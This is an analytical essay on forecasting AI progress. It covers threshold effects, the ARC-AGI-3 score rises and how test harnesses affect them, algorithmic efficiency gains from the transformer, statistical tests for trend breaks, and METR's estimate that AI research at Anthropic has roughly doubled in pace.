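Suppose that a task has 50 steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that mistakes occur independently. A system that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^50. At 90% accuracy per step, it completes about 0.5% of tasks. At 99%, it completes about 60%, more than a hundred times as many. If errors per step halve every year, the results look like this:

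| Year | Errors per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | practically none |
| 2 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 53% |

If the system attempted 100 such tasks in year three, it would probably fail all of them. In year six it would succeed at about 53, even though its errors per step fell at the same rate throughout.

Such a threshold effect can still matter a great deal. A company that needs the finished task gets almost nothing from the system in year three and a lot of work from it in year six. If the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, safety testers who record only complete successes will see only failures until shortly before the system becomes a threat. They will have several years of warning if they also record how often the system gets each step right.

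The calculation depends on how mistakes are distributed. If a system reaches 90% accuracy per step by getting every step right in nine tasks out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth, it already completes 90% of tasks, so its success rate has no sudden jump ahead. Systems that notice and fix their own mistakes also do better than p^50. A forecaster therefore needs some evidence about how errors cluster and how often the system recovers before converting accuracy per step into a date for full success.

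### What later research settled

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the scoring rule explains only some of the reported cases. It cites sharp transitions that researchers have also seen in continuous measures, in errors on single examples and in models' internal representations during training.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They found that emergent abilities appear once the loss falls to a threshold, and that the threshold remains under continuous scoring. It was therefore too strong to describe emergence as purely an artefact of measurement.

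Du's result makes forecasting difficult but not impossible. Loss tends to fall predictably as developers add computing power, so a forecaster who knew the loss at which an ability appears could estimate when a model would reach it. But forecasters generally learn that threshold only after some model has passed it. They can then estimate when other developers' models will reach it.

The transitions inside training runs are weaker evidence of a jump between model generations. A model might learn a skill in a small part of its training, but the public sees only the finished model. Finished models could still improve smoothly if each one learned a few more skills than the last.

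Lu and colleagues offer another explanation, attributing supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, the ability to use examples in a prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports the related argument that in-context learning improves predictably with model size. If this is right, many tasks could improve together because they all depend on in-context learning, but a forecaster could track that skill. The same paper notes that some researchers call an ability emergent because nobody trained the model for it. Such an ability may have developed slowly, so a list of emergent abilities can't be used as a count of sudden jumps.

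*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests checking whether a sudden ability persists under a different scoring rule, a different subset of questions and a different prompt. It also suggests checking whether researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains the ability. This last check is the hardest. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is still an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

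### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a recent test from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, have shown one of the steepest rises on record. The test consists of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the test was released in March 2026, the best score of any frontier model was 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

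The scoring formula makes steep rises likely. For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical person needs by the number the AI needs, and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five fifteenths.

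Suppose one model finishes only the first two of five levels, takes twice as many actions as a person, and scores 5%. Its successor finishes all five with as many actions as a person and scores 100%. The successor's score is twenty times as high, although it finishes only two and a half times as many levels and takes half as many actions on each.

ARC Prize also found that once frontier models understand a game, they tend to play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected them to need far more actions than people, even in games they could solve. A model that understands a game therefore gets nearly the maximum score on it, so progress in understanding quickly raises the score.

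The intermediate scores come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), *Results* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The last column shows each score divided by its shortfall from 100%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Score divided by shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.005 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.08 |
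| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 |

Whether Astra's score was a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. A straight line through the March and 24 July scores reaches about 40% in early September, which puts Astra about three months ahead. But a percentage can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100. The ratio in the last column has no such limit, and Astra was on its trend. If the ratio had kept growing at its average rate from March to July, the score in early September would have been between 60% and 68%, depending on the exact starting day in March.

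On the same scale, the March and June scores would have led a forecaster to expect about 3% or 4% by the end of July, but Claude Opus 5 scored 30% that month, roughly four to seven months early. This is a small jump by the standards of the historical studies, though four months is a long time in current AI.

These estimates are rough because the baseline is a line through only two points and the test changed. ARC Prize reworded its prompt before the June result and didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. Each score also comes from a single run. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that on 14 April the organisers changed the human baseline and republished fifteen games, so comparisons across that date mix changes in the models with changes in the test. The 0.50% figure appears in a version of the ARC-AGI-3 paper dated 20 April, so it may already reflect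 the new rules.

### One model with scores from 17.5% to 99.9%

On the day of Astra's launch, ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for the same model. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

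With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize asked for. It scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features, even with no reasoning effort. Its memory of earlier moves affected its score more than how long it thought about each move.

The same thing had happened in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company reran it with these two features switched on and no change to the model. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fairest way to compare models. OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked some features. If Anthropic's models had those features at the time, part of the gap between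 Sol and Opus 5 in the table comes from the interface.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's coverage did the same, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. Later scores also need careful comparison, because ARC Prize's results list shows 97% to 100% for several models from October and November without naming the harness. Its figure for GPT-6 is evidently from OpenAI's harness.

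The series shows that, under nearly constant conditions, the best models went from failing almost every game to doing well on most, but not which ability improved. Astra may have become better at working out unfamiliar rules, or at writing notes to itself, which the standard harness rewards. ARC Prize noticed that Astra's notes were unusually precise and compact.

Developers might also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ a lot from the public ones, so such training is less useful, but developers may still have done it.

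ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change in frontier model capabilities". But TNW reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor, 61, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models across many tests. A forecaster could reasonably record a sudden gain in learning unfamiliar games, but would need more evidence before raising her forecast for general capability.

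### The transformer's growing advantage

Single inventions are the other kind of evidence. An estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that better methods made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

The researchers took a small transformer with modern features, replaced its improvements one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than half. All the tested changes together made training only 7.9 times as efficient, including the switch to the transformer from the older LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token after another. Even with generous estimates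 for the inventions they hadn't tested, the total efficiency gain was less than 100-fold.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. In the fitted curves, C is the computing power used in training, and the error is the part that lies above an estimated minimum:

LSTM error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer error = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's error falls faster as C grows, and the two curves imply that its advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2023, the transformer made training 352 times as efficient. Compute-optimal training, a better way of dividing computing power between model size and training data, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. These multiply to a total gain of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer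 and compute-optimal training account for 88% of the total.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms is more punctuated than smooth trends suggest. That fairly describes the inventions, but their benefits arrived more gradually. If computing power grows fourfold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about half each year without any new idea. The transformer, invented in 2017, could therefore still have been adding to measured progress in 2023. Its effect looks much more like a change in the slope of progress than a jump.

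Measured progress also depends on which baseline researchers use. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a further improvement called mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend may be counting on gains that current models already have.

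The figures are very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the researchers extended their curves to training runs more than 10,000 times larger. Even with the more careful of their two methods, varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain of 485 to 35,860. The two main inventions still account for most of the gain across that range.

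Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusively shown that past gains favoured large scale, but the evidence is mixed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found only negligible changes in these exponents in historical data. Their model allowed the exponents to change gradually, so it might have missed a single change in 2017. Gundlach's experiments test the mechanism more directly, but on far smaller models than the ones that matter.

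### Error rates without a visible break

Sceptics answer that if the transformer caused a jump, it should be visible in the record of the best models. When they plot perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, against the date, they see no sudden drop when the transformer arrived. The slope may have changed, though by less than a factor of two, and even this might come from joining two series that researchers measured differently. Sceptics also note that the transformer had visible forerunners. Attention, the mechanism at its core, had already improved machine translation three years earlier.

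This record is compatible with Gundlach's results. Gundlach's estimate of the transformer's advantage is about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, and earlier estimates range from 20-fold to 60-fold. A gain in this range equals one to three years of progress, depending on whether the baseline includes only computing power, which grew about fourfold a year, or also methods, which improved nearly threefold a year. On Gundlach's curve, 77 times as much computing power reduces the error above the minimum by only a third. If developers took a year or two to adopt the new design, a fall of that size would look like a bend in a noisy graph.

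The transformer was therefore at most a modest jump, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum, followed by a lasting change in slope. Neural machine translation may be a better candidate for a jump because, from 2014, it quickly overtook hand-designed systems. Data on recent models may also improve. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress.

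The transformer's history partly supports Christiano's view that new methods give years of warning. Researchers published the design openly in 2017, and its advantage grew as developers spent more on training. But anyone who tested it only on small models would have greatly underestimated it. Gundlach and colleagues add that some inventions might perform worse than existing methods at small scale and better at large scale. The first company to try such a method in a full-sized training run could surprise everyone, including its own staff.

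### Compute-optimal training and reasoning models

Compute-optimal training, known as Chinchilla scaling, corrected an earlier rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any additional computing power on larger models. With ten times as much computing power, their rule makes the model about 5.4 times larger and the training data only 1.9 times larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, which makes each about 3.2 times larger.

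At the scale of training in 2023, the correction had the same effect as 3.7 times as much computing power, or about a year's growth. A developer that had followed the old advice could have gained this in its next training run, which would be a small jump. But Gundlach and colleagues don't know how many developers had followed it. Those that had already used more data gained less, so the effect on the best model in the world was probably smaller.

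Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, are the strongest candidate for a sudden jump, at least on some tests. *ARC-AGI-3* credits this method with the first real progress by language models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019 on which increasing model size alone had brought little improvement. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models were the first to demonstrate the method.

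The effect on general capability is harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. At the earlier rates, that equals 11 to 18 months of progress. But reasoning models also cost substantially more to run, so the gain is smaller for users on a fixed budget. Epoch AI's index began to rise faster in 2024, the year o1 appeared, so reasoning may also have contributed to a faster rate of progress, although the timing alone can't establish this.

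Reasoning models also had a visible precursor. In 2022, researchers found that language models solve problems better when a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps. ARC Prize traces o1 back to that technique through OpenAI's internal experiments. A forecaster who followed this research had about two years' notice of the method but would have had to guess how much better it would work once a developer trained a model to use it.

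## Testing whether the AI trend has broken

Reasoning models appeared in the same year that the capabilities index began to rise faster, and they may have either raised scores once or permanently increased the rate of improvement. Forecasters can distinguish these by comparing each new score with the old trend's projection for that date. The gap stays the same size after a one-time jump, but starts at zero and keeps growing after a change in slope.

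### How the gap grows

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. A breakthrough could add 8 points at once without changing the pace, or raise the pace to 28 points a year without an initial jump. The table gives the average pace, measured from just before the break, as a multiple of the old pace.

| Time since the break | Gap after the jump | Gap after the slope change | Average pace after the jump | Average pace after the slope change |
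|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8 | 8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 8 | 13 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 8 | 26 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Seven months after the break, the two cases look the same, so a single new model released then can't separate them. The gap after t years is

gap = J + d × t

where J is the size of the jump and d is the number of extra points per year. One model gives one value for the gap, and many combinations of J and d fit it. A 4-point jump followed by 7 extra points a year would also put the index 8 points ahead after seven months.

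A second model helps only if enough time has passed. After a year the two cases differ by 5 points, which could easily be scatter if scores typically land 3 points above or below their trend. After two years they differ by 18 points, which scatter is unlikely to explain.

An error in the baseline trend can look like a change in slope. If the old pace was 17 points a year but the forecaster measured it as 15, the gap between her projection and the actual results will grow by 2 points a year even though the pace hasn't changed. She can also see a false break if she chooses its date after looking at the data, because some stretch of a noisy record will nearly always look steeper than the one before it.

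### The faster trend since 2024

The break that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 is old enough for this test to be useful. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by 7 or 8 points a year, and has since risen by about 14 points a year. By September 2026 it was therefore around 16 points above the old trend, and the gap was still growing, which a jump alone wouldn't cause.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for the same change in four measures: the index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks. To imitate forecasting, the researchers fitted each of eight possible curves to the record up to some date, measured how badly it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

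On three of the four measures, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models were ahead from the start and improved two to three times as fast. Both J and d in the formula were therefore above zero, meaning that reasoning brought both a jump and a change in slope.

Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The two kinds of model also aren't clearly distinct. Around the same time, developers let models use more computing power while answering and used more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from automatic rewards. Any of these could have caused the change.

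WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which isn't what developers have been training for. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The other three measures depend largely on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The faster trend may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

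The comparison is also limited because none of Epoch's eight curves levels off, and most allow only steady or rising growth. It is a fair test of whether progress had sped up by April 2026, but it provides little evidence about whether the faster pace will last.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the public frontier

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, prompted a similar argument about a single model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. He was always sceptical of this view but considered it a valid reading of the public evidence.

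The later public record makes a large, lasting step in the frontier unlikely. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about thirteen months later. At 14 points a year, the expected score was about 165. A lasting 8-point step in between would have raised that to about 173, and a doubling of the pace from October 2025 would have raised it to about 178. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and GPT-5 may have been a little above or below the line, but it would be hard to explain a 12-point shortfall from the doubled pace that way.

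Mythos could still have been well ahead of the trend. If a model arrives six months early and no rival beats it for six months, the record jumps and then stays flat until the trend catches up. A forecaster who compares only the start and end of that period sees steady progress. Mythos might also have been a large step for Anthropic but not for the field, if Anthropic's previous models had been somewhat behind the leader.

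### Time horizons near the ceiling

METR's time horizons looked like the clearest sign of acceleration in early 2026. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but this was based on only six models. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

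The next large result was hard to interpret. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

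An interval that wide can't distinguish the proposed trends. Starting from 6 hours, a doubling every seven months predicts about 7 hours after two months, and a doubling every four months predicts about 8.5. Both are well inside the interval, which covers nearly four doublings. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. The ceiling can also hide a real break, because two models too good for the tasks will get similarly imprecise estimates even if one is far better.

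*METR Time Horizons* expects the faster pace to be temporary because developers can't keep increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning faster than their total compute. They could do so at first because they were using so little of it for reinforcement learning. Forecasters can check this explanation. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share reaches 39% after four years and 98% after five. After that it can grow only as fast as the total. The post expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of training compute.

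The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also found that results on its cyber tasks exceeded the earlier trends. This makes it less likely that the high readings come from a quirk of METR's task set. However, the cyber results are weaker evidence about AI progress in general, because a result above the trend is a single measurement of the gap and breaking into a computer system is another task with a clear right answer.

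### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A developer's internal records can give a forecaster more models to work with. METR gained access to Anthropic's records in 2026 and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

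Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys and records of spending on AI agents. It withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR believed that the two employees it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring this kind of acceleration.

On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered interviews and other internal evidence, and concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

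Most of the METR staff on the project came to hold this view, but they still disagreed among themselves. In a report that uncutnews.ch translated into German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because new discoveries get harder to make and progress depends heavily on computing power. A developer would need a remarkable increase in some other input to speed up this much.

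The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. At 1.1, there would hardly be a break. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to underlying ability and the lower figure less trustworthy. The first explanation seems to fit the public frontier better, since the frontier grew steadily over the same period.

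Combining data from several developers can also show an acceleration that no single developer experienced. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds this pattern in the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew 3- to 4-fold a year throughout, and Anthropic's grew about 10-fold.

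If one company earns 10 and triples its earnings every year, and another earns 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined earnings go from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. Annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The AI frontier, measured by the best model from any developer, can bend upward in the same way when a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one. A forecaster who sees such a bend should check each developer's trend separately before concluding that research has sped up.

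### What the unreleased models add

METR's chart includes three strong models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure of 1.9 to the newer models.

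These three models help test whether Mythos was a single step above the old trend. If it was, later models should have stayed a constant distance above that trend, and the estimated average pace since the break should have fallen over time, as it does in the table above. Instead, the estimate rose. thezvi concludes that a single step no longer fits the data once the internal models are included. This is probably right for Anthropic, although three models from four months can't show how long the faster pace will last.

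Public records can also hide an acceleration if developers take longer to release their models. Suppose a company's internal progress is 20 points a year, up from 15, and the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from two months to five over a year. The public sees only nine months of progress in that year, or 15 points, so a forecaster who didn't know about the longer delay would report no change in the trend.

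The reverse error occurs if a chart places released models at their release dates but internal models at the end of training, which makes the internal models appear too early relative to the rest. At 15 points a year, a three-month difference adds nearly 4 points to the gap. Dating both kinds of model the same way avoids this error when adding internal models to a public series.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

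METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but METR found no acceleration in that growth. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without that help.

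In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez lists a burst of hiring, a new source of data and a research breakthrough as events that could have started the acceleration in late 2025 but don't explain why it has continued. If one of them did start it, a jump in scores and a change in slope may have happened close together, and a line fitted to a single year of scores would not separate the two.

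Staff reports suggest a far larger effect than a doubling. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

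The two figures can both be roughly right. Suppose half the time needed to produce a better model is staff work and the other half is waiting for experiments and training runs to finish. If AI makes the staff work 12 times as fast, the whole process takes about 54% as long, so progress is 1.85 times as fast. Like the growth spurts Cunningham and colleagues describe, this speed-up is limited. It could never exceed a factor of 2 unless AI also shortened the waiting, for example by making experiments more efficient.

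METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would halt progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Staff also said that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. If the assistance settles at its present level, the result will be a slope change, whereas an acceleration requires AI's contribution to keep growing.

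### A verdict with most of the evidence removed

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version therefore relies heavily on benchmark scores, though METR's conclusions rest partly on the redacted evidence. METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to depend on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

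Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

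Some of the known weaknesses could make the estimate too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 1.3 times what METR measured, the speed-up of 1.9 falls to about 1.5. This is the baseline error from the gap test, and more data from 2026 can't correct it because the error is in the older data.

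Other weaknesses could instead make the measured pace too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in the most recent months. If the pace was still increasing, an average over the whole year since October 2025 would understate the latest pace. METR's index has also at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

The exact figure matters because it is near a warning threshold Anthropic has set itself, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company has promised stronger security and closer monitoring by then. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate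 more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether the company is above or below 2. A safeguard that takes effect only after a doubling is proven would probably come late.

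### Several S-curves that look like one exponential

A rival interpretation from February 2026 is that the growth has been fast but is doubtful to continue. On this view, AI capability is the product of contributions from several methods, each of which follows an S-curve: it improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. New methods arrive as old ones level off, so capability can grow exponentially for years even though no single method does. Larger training runs and reasoning could be two of these methods.

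Suppose each of three methods eventually multiplies capability by four, and each begins two years after the last.

| Year | First method | Second method | Third method | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.4 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1.4 | 23 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 45 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
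| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

By year six, the product has doubled five times in a row. A forecaster who extends this trend will predict about 90 for year seven and 180 for year eight, but growth stops at 64. She couldn't have foreseen this from the last column alone, because she also needed to track the methods separately and notice that the third was the last one available.

The same model can produce a temporary change in slope. If the third method begins a year earlier, it overlaps with the second, and capability grows 2.8-fold in each of years four and five instead of doubling. The trend seems to have broken upwards, but growth then slows to 1.4-fold in year six and stops a year sooner than before, at the same level of 64. The prediction that reinforcement learning will lose its extra pace describes one such curve.

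Neither the public index nor Anthropic's internal scores had flattened by autumn 2026. That is some evidence against an early end to the growth, but little evidence against the model, which includes no date for when the last curve will begin to level off. The main disagreement is about how soon researchers will find new methods. The curves should keep coming, perhaps closer together, if AI helps researchers find methods sooner, but there should be a gap before the next one if reasoning was a rare piece of luck. The length of the faster period can't settle this until the period has lasted longer than the known methods could sustain it.

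### The jolting hypothesis

The opposite view, known as the "jolting" hypothesis, holds that the acceleration of AI capability is itself increasing. The name comes from physics, where a jolt is a change in acceleration. If an index gains 10, 12, 14 and 16 points in successive years, its yearly gain grows by 2 points each time, so its acceleration is constant. If it gains 10, 11, 13 and 16 points, its yearly gain grows by 1, 2 and then 3 points, so its acceleration is increasing.

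Whether AI passes this test depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles steadily from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16 gains 1, 2, 4 and then 8 hours. These gains grow by 1, 2 and 4 hours, so the series has a jolt when measured in hours, even though its growth rate is constant. A claim of jolting progress is informative only if it also holds on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line and a jolt means that the growth rate rises by a larger amount each year.

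Noise is a greater obstacle. To estimate a jolt, a forecaster needs at least four evenly spaced scores and has to combine them like this:

jolt = fourth score − 3 × third score + 3 × second score − first score

Calculating the jolt triples any error in the middle two scores. If each score has an independent error of about 2 points, the jolt has an error of about 9 points, compared with about 3 points for the difference between two scores. The jolt in the example is only 1 point, so she would need many more scores, or much more accurate ones, to distinguish it from zero.

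The published estimates for Anthropic have nonetheless risen over time, as the hypothesis would predict. According to thezvi, the company's document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, the Haiku document later gave about 1.7, and METR found 1.9. But a change of method or a few good models could explain the rise, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes all three figures. If the acceleration is increasing, each successive model trained in 2027 should lie further above a line drawn at twice the old pace.

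## What expert forecasts assume about jumps, and how they have erred

A published forecast usually gives a date or a score without describing the expected path of progress. The forecaster may have extended a fixed rate of progress, let the rate rise as AI helps with research, or allowed for a sudden leap. All three can produce the same date, so a reader needs other evidence to tell which one the forecaster assumed.

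### Finding the hidden assumption

The easiest assumption to recognize is a fixed rate of progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt assumed that METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, would double every 170 days. He projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, or 8.6 doublings. If each doubling took four months instead, AI would reach that point in less than three years. He had little confidence in extrapolating the trend that far, because growth in computing power might slow and AI might start to speed up research.

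The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that progress accelerates as AI speeds up research. Its model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), estimates when AI will reach the level of an "Automated Coder", at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The acceleration makes the estimated date earlier.

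The AI Futures Project also has a simpler method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so if uplift starts at 2, three doublings of that difference raise it to 3, 5 and then 9. The forecast depends heavily on the starting value. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's leaders, put the current uplift at 2 but considered 1.04 a rough lower bound, and from 1.04 it would take more than four doublings to reach 2. Changing these numbers makes the curve steeper or flatter but can't produce a sudden jump.

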